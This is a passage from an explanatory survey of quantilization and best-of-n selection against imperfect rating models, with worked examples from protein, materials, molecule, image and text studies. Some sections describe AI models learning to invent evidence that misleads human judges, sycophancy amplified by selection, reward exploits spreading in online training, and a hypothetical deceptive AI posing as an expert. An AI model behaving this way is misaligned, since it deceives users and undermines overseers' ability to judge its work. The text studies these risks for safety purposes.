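2. Set a temporary target Sₜ from a high percentile of the predicted values.
3. Give each sample the weight (γ(x)/πₜ(x))·P(Sₜ | x).
4. Retrain the generator on the weighted samples.

The factor γ(x)/πₜ(x) is an importance weight, which corrects for sampling from πₜ instead of γ. Without it, each round multiplies a protein's probability by the rating model's score again. Suppose two proteins are equally common at first, and their chances of meeting a fixed target are 0.8 and 0.4. After ten rounds without importance weights, the first is 1,024 times as common as the second. With the weights, it stays twice as common after any number of rounds.

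The weights also counteract retraining errors. If the current generator makes some sequence 1,000 times as often as the original did, the importance weight divides that sequence's influence by 1,000. This correction requires a reliable γ(x), but generators can assign high likelihoods to unfamiliar inputs. Brookes and colleagues mention this problem and report that they didn't see it in their setting.

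The method still fails when the target is very demanding, because 1/P(S) is then enormous. In the invented example, if the rating model is certain of its scores and the target is any rating above 10, π* consists entirely of artefacts.

Brookes and colleagues tested the method on a dataset of fluorescent proteins. They fitted a separate model to the measurements and treated its output as the true rating for any sequence. They then trained the rating model and the generator on 5,000 sequences from the dimmest fifth, so the search had to move well beyond its data. They compared eight methods, including their own, using three versions of the rating model: a single neural network and ensembles of five and 20. Each sampling method could draw 10,000 sequences per run.

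All three versions were severely biased on the brighter sequences they hadn't seen. Conditioning by adaptive sampling reached the highest true brightness. The three methods with no tie to the starting distribution, including the 2018 one, moved into regions where the predictions were wrong. These results come from only three runs for each version, and the "true" brightness values came from a model.

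### Updating the rating model during the search

Another way to deal with unreliable predictions is to adapt the rating model as the generator moves. Fannjiang and Listgarten (2020), in *Autofocused oracles for model-based design*, do this without any new measurements. After each round they retrain the rating model on the original data, weighting each example by

w(x) = πₜ(x)/p₀(x),

where p₀ is the distribution of the training examples. An example that the current generator would produce five times as often as p₀ counts five times. The rating model thus becomes more accurate where the search is now, at the expense of regions it has left.

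The theory behind this concerns the average gap between the predicted and true probability of meeting the target, over the current generator's outputs. If the gap is ε, the true success rate is within ε of the predicted one. The retraining reduces an upper bound on this gap, but Fannjiang and Listgarten say it isn't clear how to estimate the gap itself.

The amount of data is a second difficulty. The effective number of examples is (Σw)²/Σw², which equals 100 if 100 examples share all the weight equally. As the generator moves away from the data, this number shrinks and the predictions become noisier. In their main experiment, the researchers raised every weight to the power 0.2, which turns a weight of 32 into a weight of 2.

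That experiment was a search for superconductors that work at high temperatures. A model fitted to the full dataset of 21,263 materials supplied the true values. The researchers based the training data on the lower 80% and ran six search methods, testing each with both a fixed and an updated rating model. The table shows the median true temperature of each method's top-rated fifth, and the share of those designs that beat the best value in the training data.

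| Search method | Median, fixed | Median, updated | Beat the best, fixed | Beat the best, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning by adaptive sampling | 51.5 K | 76.4 K | 0.11% | 3.78% |
| Design by adaptive sampling | 57.0 K | 78.9 K | 0.11% | 4.4% |
| Reward-weighted regression | 43.4 K | 71.4 K | 0.05% | 1.60% |
| Feedback method | 49.2 K | 64.2 K | 0.14% | 0.86% |
| Cross-entropy method | 34.5 K | 67.0 K | 0.00% | 1.69% |
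| CMA-ES (an evolutionary search) | 42.1 K | 50.2 K | 0.00% | 0.01% |

Updating raised the median for every method, but in every case at least 95% of the selected designs still fell short of the best known value. New samples from the training distribution would have beaten that value only 0.0059% of the time.

The tie to the original generator made less difference here than in the protein experiment. Design by adaptive sampling, which lacks that tie, had slightly higher medians than the method that has it, but less accurate predictions. With CMA-ES, the typical prediction error was 27,493 degrees with a fixed rating model and still about 9,500 with an updated one, since reweighting can't add measurements in a region that has none.

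### Adding new scores

Some loops do gather new information. The system in *Sample-Efficient Optimization in the Latent Space of Deep Generative Models* (Tripp, Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato, 2020) searches a VAE's latent space for promising molecules, computes their actual scores, adds both to the training data and periodically retrains the VAE.

A few new molecules would normally have almost no effect on a model trained on hundreds of thousands. The researchers therefore weight each molecule in proportion to

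1/(kN + rank),

where N is the number of molecules, the best one has rank 0, and k sets how strongly the weights favour the top. With k = 0.001, the top 1% gets about 35% of the total weight. If 50 new molecules outrank everything in a collection of 250,000, they get about 2.6% of the weight, compared with 0.02% if all molecules counted equally. The low-scoring molecules keep some weight, which helps to prevent the VAE from overfitting to a handful of examples.

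The score in their chemistry test was based on how readily a molecule dissolves in an oily liquid rather than in water. Each run computed 500 new scores, and the VAE was retrained after every 50. The median best score across five runs was 5.65 with neither weighting nor retraining, 5.95 with weighting alone, and 21.20 with both. The best run reached 27.84. The highest score the researchers knew of from an earlier machine learning method was 11.84, after about 5,000 evaluations, although a more specialised chemistry method had reached 18.39 after 100.

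However, all the high-scoring molecules were extremely large, and earlier work had already reported that larger molecules score higher on this test. The new scores were correct, so they could fix errors in the system's predictions, but a molecule could still score high without being a useful drug. Tripp and colleagues take the large molecules as evidence that their method can find solutions outside the training distribution. The same result means that the generator can't be relied on to keep outputs ordinary.

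None of these three studies made a protein, material or molecule in a laboratory. Their comparisons show how the methods behave when a computed score is used instead of a measurement.

### Selecting at each step or over the whole sequence

Selection can also compound within a single output. Suppose a plan has T steps and a system keeps the top fraction q of the options at each step. Each step can multiply the density ratio by 1/q, so the whole plan can become (1/q)ᵀ times as likely as under γ. With q = 0.1 and ten steps, the plan can become ten billion times as likely. If the system generates whole plans and keeps the top fraction q of them, the ratio stays at 1/q.

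Selecting at each step needs far fewer draws than selecting whole plans to reach the same average rating. Suppose each of ten steps adds an independent amount to the predicted rating, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Taking the top tenth at every step gives an average total of 17.5 and needs about 100 draws. Taking the top tenth of whole plans gives an average of only 5.5. To reach 17.5 by selecting whole plans, a system would have to keep about the top one in 26 million, which requires far too many draws for most uses. But for the same average rating, selecting whole plans gives a limit on harm that is nearly 400 times stricter than selecting at each step.

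How much this matters depends on how harm arises. If each step causes its own harm, unaffected by the other steps, selecting at each step multiplies the expected total harm by at most 1/q. Taylor made an assumption of this kind when she extended quantilizers to repeated choices. But some harms require several steps together. If a disaster requires a particular choice at each of three steps in a row, and each choice has a 1% probability under γ, the disaster has a probability of one in a million. Selecting at each step with q = 0.1 can raise the probability of each choice to 10% and that of the disaster to one in 1,000.

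Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment theorist, worked out a version of quantilization for an agent whose actions affect its later situation. The setting is a Markov decision process, in which the agent moves between a finite number of states and its next state depends only on its current state and action. Each state s has a known reward R(s) and an unknown, non-negative penalty. We know only a limit on the average penalty under a trusted reference policy σ, such as a human operator's behaviour.

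Let Z_π(s) be the share of time that a policy π spends in state s, with earlier steps usually counting more. The policy with the best guarantee maximises

E[R] − η·max Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s),

where E[R] is the average reward under π, the maximum runs over all states, and η sets the weight of the penalty. The reason is the same as for a single choice, since the worst possible penalty falls entirely on the state that π visits most disproportionately. If η is the average amount by which the reward overrates the reference policy's behaviour, the result is a lower limit on the true value. For a single choice by a quantilizer, it becomes the earlier formula E_π[r̂] − k/q.

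For example, suppose human drivers keep a warehouse robot in a narrow aisle 1% of the time. A policy that keeps it there half the time has a ratio of 50, and with η = 0.01 the deduction is 0.5. If the drivers spend at least 1% of their time in every state, the ratio cannot exceed 100, even over a million steps. Kosoy also shows that a computer can find the best policy efficiently, and that this policy may have to choose actions at random.

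The ratio stays small because the penalty depends on one state at a time. To cover a disaster that requires three particular choices in a row, each state would have to include the recent choices. There would then be many more states, each rarer under the reference policy, so the ratio could be larger.

*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* describes a way to keep the guarantee for whole plans while choosing one step at a time. Gillen starts from the distribution over complete plans that a quantilizer would use. The system draws the first action from that distribution, then the second action given the first, and so on.

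Suppose there are ten possible actions at each of two steps, which makes 100 equally likely plans, and the quantilizer keeps the best ten. If four of those ten begin with action A, the quantilizer chooses A with probability 0.4 and then picks one of the four continuations at random. Each of the ten plans has probability 0.1, so its density ratio is 10. Selecting the top tenth separately at each step would always return the same plan, with a ratio of 100.

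Doing this exactly requires counting the good plans that begin with each action. That is easy with 100 plans but impossible with billions, so a practical system would need a model that estimates the proportions, and its errors could accumulate over the steps. Gillen expects that a generally useful planner may have to be learned, and warns that such a planner could hide how strongly it was optimising. He also points out that a quantilizer might build a successor that maximises, so a single step in an otherwise ordinary plan could remove the limit on everything that follows. He tentatively suggests penalising policies that gain much more power than expected.

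### Gradual improvement through online generative modelling

Sam Marks sees a possible safety advantage in repeated selection. His *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* concerns the online decision transformer, a network that first learns to imitate recorded episodes of behaviour, each labelled with the reward it earned. The system then prompts the network for behaviour that would earn a reward in, say, the top 5% of those recorded. It carries out that behaviour, records the actual reward, adds the episode to the training data and retrains the network. As the rewards improve, the threshold for the top 5% rises.

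If the human examples never include knocking over a vase, the network is unlikely to start doing so. Marks also expects new behaviour to spread slowly, which would give people time to intervene. In his example, the system stores 10,000 episodes, and in one of them it has accidentally found a way to exploit the reward. The other 499 episodes in the top 5% are ordinary, so a network that fits them well should use the exploit only rarely.

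The arithmetic of quantilization shows how long this might last. If the network fits its memory exactly, it uses the exploit in 0.2% of new episodes. Each time new episodes replace the whole memory, the rate rises, first to 4%, then to 80%, and then to 100%. Somebody who reads 100 random episodes at each stage has an 18% chance of seeing the exploit when the rate is 0.2% and a 98% chance when it is 4%, so there is only a little time to notice it. If the system retrains after every episode and discards the oldest each time, the exploit takes over after roughly 3,000 episodes.

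A commenter on *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* objected that the change could happen all at once. Suppose earlier rewards averaged 100 and one episode earned 10,000. A capable network might sharply raise its estimate of the possible rewards and aim for the new level immediately. Marks replied that the system, not the network, calculates the target from the recorded rewards, and that the network trains on the whole memory, in which the exploit is still rare. He conceded that the exploit could spread faster if the system strongly favoured high rewards when setting targets.

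Marks's reply seems right for a network that fits its memory closely. But a large network may generalise from one episode to many related exploits, and his argument doesn't establish a limit on how quickly that happens. Another commenter suggested adding exploits to NetHack, a complex computer game, to test whether the system finds and uses them.

Marks raised the same idea in the discussion of *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, where Jermyn had worried about asking a model for the work of the world's best biologist. Marks suggested asking only for the work of a pretty good biologist, and letting the model's idea of "pretty good" rise as it trained on its own results. Jermyn agreed that this seemed better than asking for superhuman work directly, since the model might be less likely to switch suddenly from imitating a person to imitating a dangerous AI. He still didn't find it very comforting,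 because a continuous path could lead from a median human to a very dangerous model. Five exact rounds at 5% amount to selecting the top one in 3.2 million, even if the model changes gradually. Any extra safety has to come from people who check the model between rounds, and they would have to recognise danger in behaviour only slightly different from what they last approved.

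## Realistic outputs that the rating model still misjudges

A rating model can overrate two kinds of output. The first is unlike any real example, such as static or gibberish, and a good generator rarely produces it. The second looks ordinary but has a flaw that the rating model misses or even rewards, such as a fluent answer with an invented fact. If a good generator's training examples contain such flaws, it reproduces them about as often as they occur there, and selecting for high ratings can make them far more common.

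### A flaw in one sample in twenty

Suppose 5% of the generator's samples have a flaw that people would mark down on careful examination, but the rating model scores every flawed sample above every sound one. A quantilizer with q = 0.05 then returns only flawed outputs. The guarantee still holds, because it allows the flaw to become up to 1/q = 20 times as common, and 20 × 5% is 100%. The same q limits an artefact that appears in one in a million samples to one in 50,000 outputs.

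Best-of-n has the same problem. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact formula for how much it changes the frequency of any behaviour:

n · Cov(g, Uⁿ⁻¹).

g is 1 if an output shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, U is the output's percentile by predicted rating (between 0 and 1), and Cov is the covariance over the generator's samples. The behaviour becomes more common if the outputs that show it have a higher average Uⁿ⁻¹ than the rest. In the example, the formula gives a rise of 59 percentage points at n = 20, so 64% of the outputs are flawed. At n = 100, 99.4% of them are flawed.

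A weaker preference for the flaw would still matter. Suppose the predicted ratings of unflawed samples follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the flaw adds one point. Then 23% of the top 5% of samples are flawed, as are about 36% of the top 1%.

Recognising a common flaw is harder than sampling an example of it. If a flaw appears in 5% of outputs, 60 random samples have a 95% chance of including at least one example, but an engineer who reads them may miss the flaw for the same reason that the raters did.

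### Realistic images that classifiers get wrong

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, deliberately searched for such outputs. They trained GANs on handwritten digits, house numbers and celebrity faces. Each GAN takes a category label as well as a latent vector, so it can produce, say, a new handwritten 3. They then attacked a classifier by adjusting the latent vector to reduce the sum of three penalties:

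- The first falls as the classifier under attack becomes more confident in a wrong label.
- The second rises if any latent number moves more than a small distance from its random starting value. Without it, the search might find the same image every time.
- The third rises if a separate classifier, trained along with the GAN, stops recognising the intended category.

Five crowd workers labelled each image, and the majority vote counted as the true label. Workers could answer that the image didn't belong to any category. On real handwritten digits, the majority was right 99.6% of the time. An attack succeeded if the classifier chose a wrong label and the majority of workers chose the intended one.

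Proofs guaranteed that small pixel changes could fool one digit classifier at most 35.0% of the time and another at most 5.8%. The latent search succeeded against them 86.6% and 88.8% of the time, respectively. This doesn't contradict the proofs, which cover only small changes to existing images. Against adversarially trained classifiers, the search succeeded for 85.2% of digits, 84.2% of house numbers and 91.1% of faces.

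The images were recognisable, unlike the fooling images described earlier, but not perfectly realistic. When people saw a synthetic digit beside a real one, they identified the synthetic digit 77% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

These success rates measure how easily a search can find misjudged images, not how often a generator produces them. The classifiers' error rate on ordinary images is a better guide to how often that happens, and it was between 1.6% and 3.7% for the three with adversarial training. The classifiers are all small and old, but the 2026 experiment on robust classifiers described earlier also used a GAN to find images on which newer classifiers disagreed with people.

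### Length, confidence and agreement in text

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured what rating models for text wrongly reward. It tested five public models, including the one at the top of a standard ranking.

One test of the effect of length used school mathematics problems. Each had a short correct answer (171 words on average), a wrong answer of similar length, and a padded correct answer (477 words). The oldest rating model did no better than chance when the correct answer was short, but usually picked it when it was long. Several newer models were more likely to reject a correct answer if it was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

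All five models rated a wrong answer higher when it was stated bluntly than when it began with an admission of uncertainty. Adding that admission to a correct answer cut the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average.

The researchers also tested flattery, using only questions on which the rating model could identify the right answer. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured agreement in 24% to 63% of cases. All these answers can look ordinary, because a generator trained on human writing will often produce confident, padded or agreeable text.

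Shapira and colleagues tested whether selection amplifies this last bias. For each of many prompts in which a user expressed a false belief, they had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. Public rating models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. On those prompts, best-of-n returned more agreement with the false belief as n increased, while on the rest it returned less. An engineer who looked only at the average over all prompts could therefore miss that selection made the answers less truthful on a large share of them.

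Rating models that score reasoning step by step have a similar weakness. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, they give longer steps higher scores even when the logic is the same.

### When the raters themselves are wrong

The problems so far come from errors in the rating model. But if people give high ratings to false or flattering answers, a model that predicts their ratings perfectly will also rate those answers highly.

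A slight bias among raters can have a large effect. Rating models usually learn from comparisons between pairs of outputs, and the standard training method makes the difference between two ratings equal to the logarithm of the odds that people prefer the first output to the second. Suppose raters prefer an answer that agrees with a false belief to an equally well-written correction 60% of the time. A rating model that learns this preference exactly scores the agreeing answer log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, higher. If a developer fine-tunes the generator with a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the optimum multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.41/0.1), or about 58. A generator that agreed with false beliefs 5% of the time would then do so 75% of the time.

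Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested a method very close to best-of-n. They trained a rating model on 56,283 conversations between people and a language model to predict how much a reply will change a person's mind. In new conversations about British politics, the system drew at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

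With open Llama models, this selection increased the average change in opinion by 2.32 percentage points. The smaller of the two Llama models rose from about 6 points to about 9, level with a much larger commercial model. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points, perhaps because their candidate replies varied less.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the prompting and training methods that made models more persuasive made their claims less accurate. The developers wanted persuasion here, so the rating model worked as intended. But when raters reward answers that convince them, a rating model meant to measure quality may partly measure persuasiveness.

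The same thing happened unintentionally in an earlier experiment. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. They approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs after fine-tuning, although the share of correct outputs barely changed.

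On the passage questions, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one rating model, and from 47% to 70% with another. The fine-tuned models had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence. Their programs became harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the judges wrote. The time limits probably made the judges easier to mislead, but many people who supply ratings also work quickly.

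### Harmful content that scores well

A generator trained on human writing can also reproduce the scams, propaganda and bad medical advice in it. The covariance formula applies to any behaviour, so selection makes harmful text rarer if the rating model scores it low. But selection can amplify harmful text that reads well, such as a convincing article about a dangerous cure, because the rating model may score it highly.

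Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, mentioned earlier, raises the extreme case that strong selection may favour plans in the voice of a deceptive AI posing as a human expert. The post doesn't estimate how likely this is, but a made-up example shows how it depends on the strength of selection. Suppose the ratings of ordinary plans are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One sample in a million is a deceptive plan, and the ratings of these plans are normally distributed with a mean of 4 and the same spread. Then about one plan in 1,200 is deceptive among the top thousandth by rating, but more than a third are among the top one in 2.2 million. A deceptive plan, unlike an image of static, may also look excellent to the person who checks it.

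According to one reply, unsafe training data is a more important problem than the statistics of filtering. On this view, quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems without a generator when the training distribution is already safe and the task needs little filtering. They aren't meant to make a generator safer.

The arithmetic partly supports the reply, because if the generator produces harmful text a tenth as often, the system can select ten times as strongly under the same limit on harm. When harmful text is common, it makes sense to start by cleaning the data. In Jermyn's case, though, the text is already so rare that nobody is likely to find it in the data. It may not even be there, since a language model can combine what it has learned in new ways. Limiting the selection may then be the only practical protection. Even so, the guarantee is of little use without a limit on the possible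 harm, and Jermyn doubts that a useful limit exists.

### Partial remedies

Better ratings address the cause most directly. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, groups of people without time limits had supplied the correct answers to the passage questions, so careful examination does catch many of these errors, but it is too expensive for most training data. Shapira and colleagues suggest a cheaper change: having someone other than the person who wrote the prompt rate the answers. They expect the bias towards agreement to be strongest when people judge replies to their own mistaken beliefs, but they haven't tested this.

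Developers also try to correct rating models one known bias at a time. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found that this can cause a different problem. They fine-tuned a language model with a penalty on length, and its answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens on average. But its stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the length penalty, the same fine-tuning left both at their original levels. One likely reason is that hedges make answers longer, and rating models already give higher ratings to answers without them.

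Some corrections fail because they are tested on different comparisons from the ones the system uses to select outputs. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published method that adjusts ratings for length. Across all answers pooled, the method cut the average correlation between length and rating from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt, and in those comparisons the four strongest rating models favoured short answers after the adjustment. For three of them, this new bias was larger than the original one.

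They also prove that it is impossible to tell from any score computed on a fixed test set whether a correction has removed a bias or moved it, because that also depends on the generator. None of the 30 published works they surveyed had enough evidence to show which had happened. They recommend running best-of-n or fine-tuning with the corrected model, on at least two generators, and measuring length, confidence and flattery in the outputs.

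Fein and colleagues tested their correction with best-of-64 selection. The correction removes the direction in the rating model's internal features that separates long correct answers from short ones. The average correlation between length and rating among answers to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and accuracy on mathematics rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. The same approach didn't work for flattery, because it couldn't reduce agreement with mistaken users without reducing agreement with users who were right or doing other damage.

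Shapira and colleagues address flattery by deriving the smallest penalty that stops fine-tuning from increasing agreement with false beliefs. Applying the penalty would require a detector for such agreement, and optimisation could exploit the detector's errors too.

Combining several rating models in an ensemble helps when their errors differ. Song and colleagues tested five other classifiers on the digits that had fooled one classifier but that people could read. Without added pixel noise, those five labelled 77% to 95% of the digits correctly, so a majority vote would probably have caught most of the errors. The biases of models that rate text look much less independent. All five models tested by Fein and colleagues preferred blunt wrong answers to hedged ones, and averaging their scores would keep that preference. Training several models on ratings from the same people can't correct a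 mistake that those people share.

Cleaning the generator's training set makes the flaw rarer in its samples, whatever the rating model prefers. In the example with 5% flawed samples, suppose a filter removes 90% of the flawed training examples. About 0.5% of the new generator's samples are then flawed, and an output selected from the top 5% by rating is flawed about 10% of the time instead of always. Everything in the top 0.5% is still flawed. The filter also has to recognise the flaw, and a filter that can do so could equally be used to reject candidates. If the flaw is a falsehood that everyone involved believes, there will be no filter for it.

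## Whether the outputs can be better than the generator's training data

Selection improves a generator's average output, but that doesn't mean it can beat the best example in the training data. For a perfect generator, we can calculate how likely this is. Suppose the generator exactly reproduces the distribution that its M training examples came from, and the rating model ranks everything correctly. If we draw n new samples and pool them with the examples, every item in the pool has the same chance of being the best. A new sample therefore beats all the training examples with probability

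n/(n + M).

With a million training photographs and 1,000 samples, the probability is about 0.1%. An even chance takes a million samples.

### What selection costs

Each bit of selection halves the share of the base distribution that remains. A quantilizer with fraction q therefore applies log₂(1/q) bits and needs about 1/q samples for each output. The table uses the ordinary photographs from the invented example and ignores the artefacts.

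| Bits of selection | Samples per output | Average predicted rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 32 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.37 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 4.96 |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 6.17 |

The first ten bits raise the average rating by 3.37 points and require about a thousand samples per output. The next ten add only 1.59 points and require a thousand times as many samples. Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that quantilizing probably can't compete with training a bigger model for longer.

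A comparison of two image generators fits this conclusion. *GLIDE* (2021) compared its text-to-image diffusion model, also called GLIDE, with DALL-E, an older generator trained with roughly as much compute. When neither model's samples were selected, people found GLIDE's picture more realistic 91% of the time and a better match to the caption 83% of the time. The researchers then ranked DALL-E's samples with CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a caption, and used only the top ones. GLIDE, still without selection, won 89% of the time on realism and 71% on caption match. Selection helped DALL-E match captions, which is what CLIP measures, but GLIDE still won by a wide margin.

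A reply to Jermyn's post suggests avoiding repeated sampling by training a student model on the filtered outputs. Suppose an engineer selects 100,000 pictures at q = 1/1,000, which takes 100 million generator runs. The student then makes each similar picture in one run instead of a thousand. After about 100,000 pictures, it has saved as many runs as it took to make its training set, ignoring the compute used to train it. But if the student copies the quantilizer perfectly, its outputs go no further beyond the generator's training data than the quantilizer's do.

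### Whether power and danger rise together

Jermyn objects that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its generator to the extent that it is more powerful. A model that imitates a good person is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve hard problems in quantum chemistry, because both are rare under the base distribution. Stronger selection can make both more common. Taylor's paper describes a variant called "targeted impact" that is supposed to avoid this trade-off, but Jermyn couldn't see how it differed from ordinary quantilization.

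His conclusion is right about the guarantee, which allows useful and harmful outputs to become more common by the same factor. How much more common each actually becomes depends on how the rating model ranks the outputs. Suppose one plan in 1,000 solves a problem, one in a million causes a disaster, and the rating model ranks all the solutions at the top. A quantilizer with q = 1/1,000 then always returns a solution. The chance of disaster ranges from zero, if no solution is disastrous, to one in 1,000, if every disastrous plan is also a solution. If disasters are as common among solutions as among other plans, the chance stays at one in a million.

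Power and danger therefore rise together only if the plans that rate highly also tend to be harmful. Jermyn's example of a deceptive AI posing as a human expert shows how this could happen. This is consistent with the earlier reply that quantilizers should be safer than systems without a generator, because a quantilizer can be more dangerous than its generator and still much safer than a maximiser.

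Another argument from the same forums claims that a quantilizer is no better than a perfect optimiser whose output is limited to a short string of bits. It has two parts, both of which ignore small constants:

- **The quantilizer does at least as well.** If the base distribution favours strategies with short descriptions, any strategy that fits in n bits has a probability of at least about 2⁻ⁿ. A quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ therefore does as well as the best of these strategies.
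- **The optimiser does at least as well.** A pseudo-random program can list samples from the base distribution in a fixed order. About one in 2ⁿ of them belongs to the top 2⁻ⁿ, so the first of these appears after roughly 2ⁿ samples. Writing down its position takes about n bits, so the optimiser can choose it too.

The post calls quantilizers a failure because researchers at MIRI had already considered limiting an AI's output and weren't satisfied with that approach.

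The claim about the optimiser also holds for a trained generator, since choosing the best of 1,024 numbered samples amounts to choosing a ten-bit number. But the claim about the quantilizer fails, because a trained generator doesn't favour everything with a short description. For example, 24 bits can specify any image of a single colour, but each such image has a probability of only about 2⁻¹⁸⁰⁹ under the Glow model described earlier. If the rating model badly overrated one of these images, an optimiser with 24 bits could choose it, while a quantilizer would return it often only if q were close to 2⁻¹⁸⁰⁹. Counting bits therefore leaves out the generator's main contribution, which is to determine which outputs are available to choose from.

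### The most face-like face

A dispute about faces raises the question of whether staying close to a generator also rules out the best outputs. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) listed what she saw as gaps in the argument that superhuman AI threatens human survival. One concerns the claim that human values are fragile, so that leaving out a single part could ruin the result. Grace replied that faces are fragile in the same way, since a face without a nose no longer looks like a typical face, yet models that learn to produce faces don't usually leave out the nose.

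Nate Soares of MIRI answered that he would be impressed when the "allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He argued that if you ask a model for the most face-like image possible, the result isn't much like a human face. The fooling images described earlier support his argument in the case of ordinary classifiers.

Defenders of the analogy objected that nobody generates faces by searching for the highest possible score. A face generator samples from a distribution, and a guided diffusion model combines a prior over images with a discriminator that checks whether they fit the request. One defender also noted that Grace's point was narrower than Soares assumed. Grace claimed only that learned models of faces don't leave out important features, which experience supports.

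Leo Gao, who led the over-optimisation experiments described earlier, thought the two sides were talking about different things. Producing typical faces shows that a model has learned a distribution, but getting a really good essay requires a judge of quality that stays reliable when a system optimises hard against it. In the terms used here, Grace's example is evidence that γ is learnable, while Soares's objection is about r̂.

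Gao accepted that staying close to a prior keeps images realistic, but said it does this by trading quality for typicality. This sacrifices little quality when generating faces, because faces are common in the training data. He thought the approach would fail for planning, because most good futures would look very strange from today's perspective.

The KL penalty described earlier makes this trade, since it holds back a rare masterpiece as strongly as an equally rare artefact.

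### Guiding a generator that never saw faces

Gao also made a testable prediction. Suppose someone trains a diffusion model on every kind of image except those containing faces, then uses a classifier to guide it towards faces. He expected that getting good faces that weren't weird and nightmarish would be very fiddly or impossible.

*GLIDE* had already reported something close to this test. To limit misuse, the paper trained a smaller version of its model on about 67 million images after filtering out pictures of people. On its own, this version never produced a recognisable human in the paper's tests. The paper then used a public program for CLIP-guided diffusion to combine it with a CLIP model whose training data did include people. For requests such as "a happy person", the combination had some ability to make "face-like objects", including some recognisable facial expressions.

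This agrees with the prediction, but other causes could explain the poor faces. The filtered model was small, and it also drew orange triangles badly, although the filters hadn't targeted triangles. The guidance was crude because this CLIP model hadn't been trained to judge noisy, half-finished pictures. With a public generator trained on ImageNet, the same program often gave more recognisable results, but the paper describes their quality as roughly similar. The filter may also have missed some people. A check of 1,024 images found no mistakes, but it can't rule out an error rate of 0.3%, which would leave about 200,000 pictures of people in the training set. Any leftover pictures would have made faces easier to produce, so this possible flaw doesn't weaken the support for Gao.

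*When Model Knowledge meets Diffusion Model* (2025) reports a contrary result. It identifies ten kinds of image that the generator Stable Diffusion 2 struggled with but its successor, Stable Diffusion 3, handled well. It then trains a classifier on examples made with the newer model and uses that classifier to steer the older one. The older generator's pictures then closely resembled the examples, even for categories that the paper says it had never seen. One prompt was for a fashion model on a digital runway. The older generator probably knew about people, clothes and runways already, so this is a much easier test than generating faces when the training data has no pictures of people.

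In *Discovery and Expansion of New Domains within Diffusion Models*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023) used a diffusion model trained only on dog faces. They ran its steps backwards to turn a photograph of a human face into noise, then ran them forwards without adding randomness, which reproduced the photograph accurately. The model could therefore draw a human face if it started from the right noise, even though it drew dogs when sampled from ordinary random noise.

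The noise vectors for human faces were centred about 33 units away from those for dogs. If both groups have a spread of roughly one unit in every direction, the chance that random noise falls closer to the human centre is around 10⁻⁶². Best-of-n would never find such a face, however good the rating model was. To make new images of an unseen subject, Zhu and colleagues started from 1,000 real examples and searched near their noise vectors, rejecting about 84% of the candidates. Human faces were harder to generate than more distant subjects, because the images tended to turn back into dogs.

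*Transflow Learning* (2019) reports a similar limit for a normalizing flow trained on celebrity faces. Steering it with images of many things that weren't strictly human faces worked, but the samples became visually meaningless when nobody could see a face in the steering images.

### New combinations of familiar parts

Diffusion models do much better when the parts of a new image are familiar and only the combination is new. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) tested models on combinations of simple coloured shapes that were missing from the training data, such as a small blue triangle. The models learned to draw a new combination sooner when it differed from the training examples in fewer attributes.

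The paper explains that a picture is right only if every attribute is right, so the success rates multiply. If a model gets shape, size and colour right 90% of the time each, it gets all three right 73% of the time. If its success on colour falls to 20%, the rate for all three drops to 16%. One weak skill can therefore hide that the model has nearly learned the others.

*Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (Bradley, 2025) tests whether a model can draw more objects than any of its training pictures contained. Only some models could, and in those, the denoising correction to each part of the picture depended only on a few relevant pixels and the relevant part of the instructions. Such a model can add another object without having seen the whole arrangement before. When Bradley forced a failing model to work this way, it succeeded too.

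A model can also fill gaps between its training examples. In *Going beyond Compositions, DDPMs Can Produce Zero-Shot Interpolations*, Deschenaux, Krawczuk and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model and a classifier on faces that were clearly smiling or clearly not smiling, then guided the diffusion model equally towards both categories. If the classifier, which acts as the rating model here, gives a smile the probability p, this guidance favours pictures with a high p(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.5. The diffusion model produced faces with slight smiles, which the researchers had removed from the training data.

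None of these results shows that a model can invent a part that is missing from its training data. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) lists this as a limitation because its experiments only recombine known factors. The paper adds that large models may have learned so many parts that most new requests are just new combinations of them. This seems plausible for photographs, but some combinations can still be too unusual for a model to produce. The full GLIDE model failed on requests for a cat with eight legs and a car with triangular wheels.

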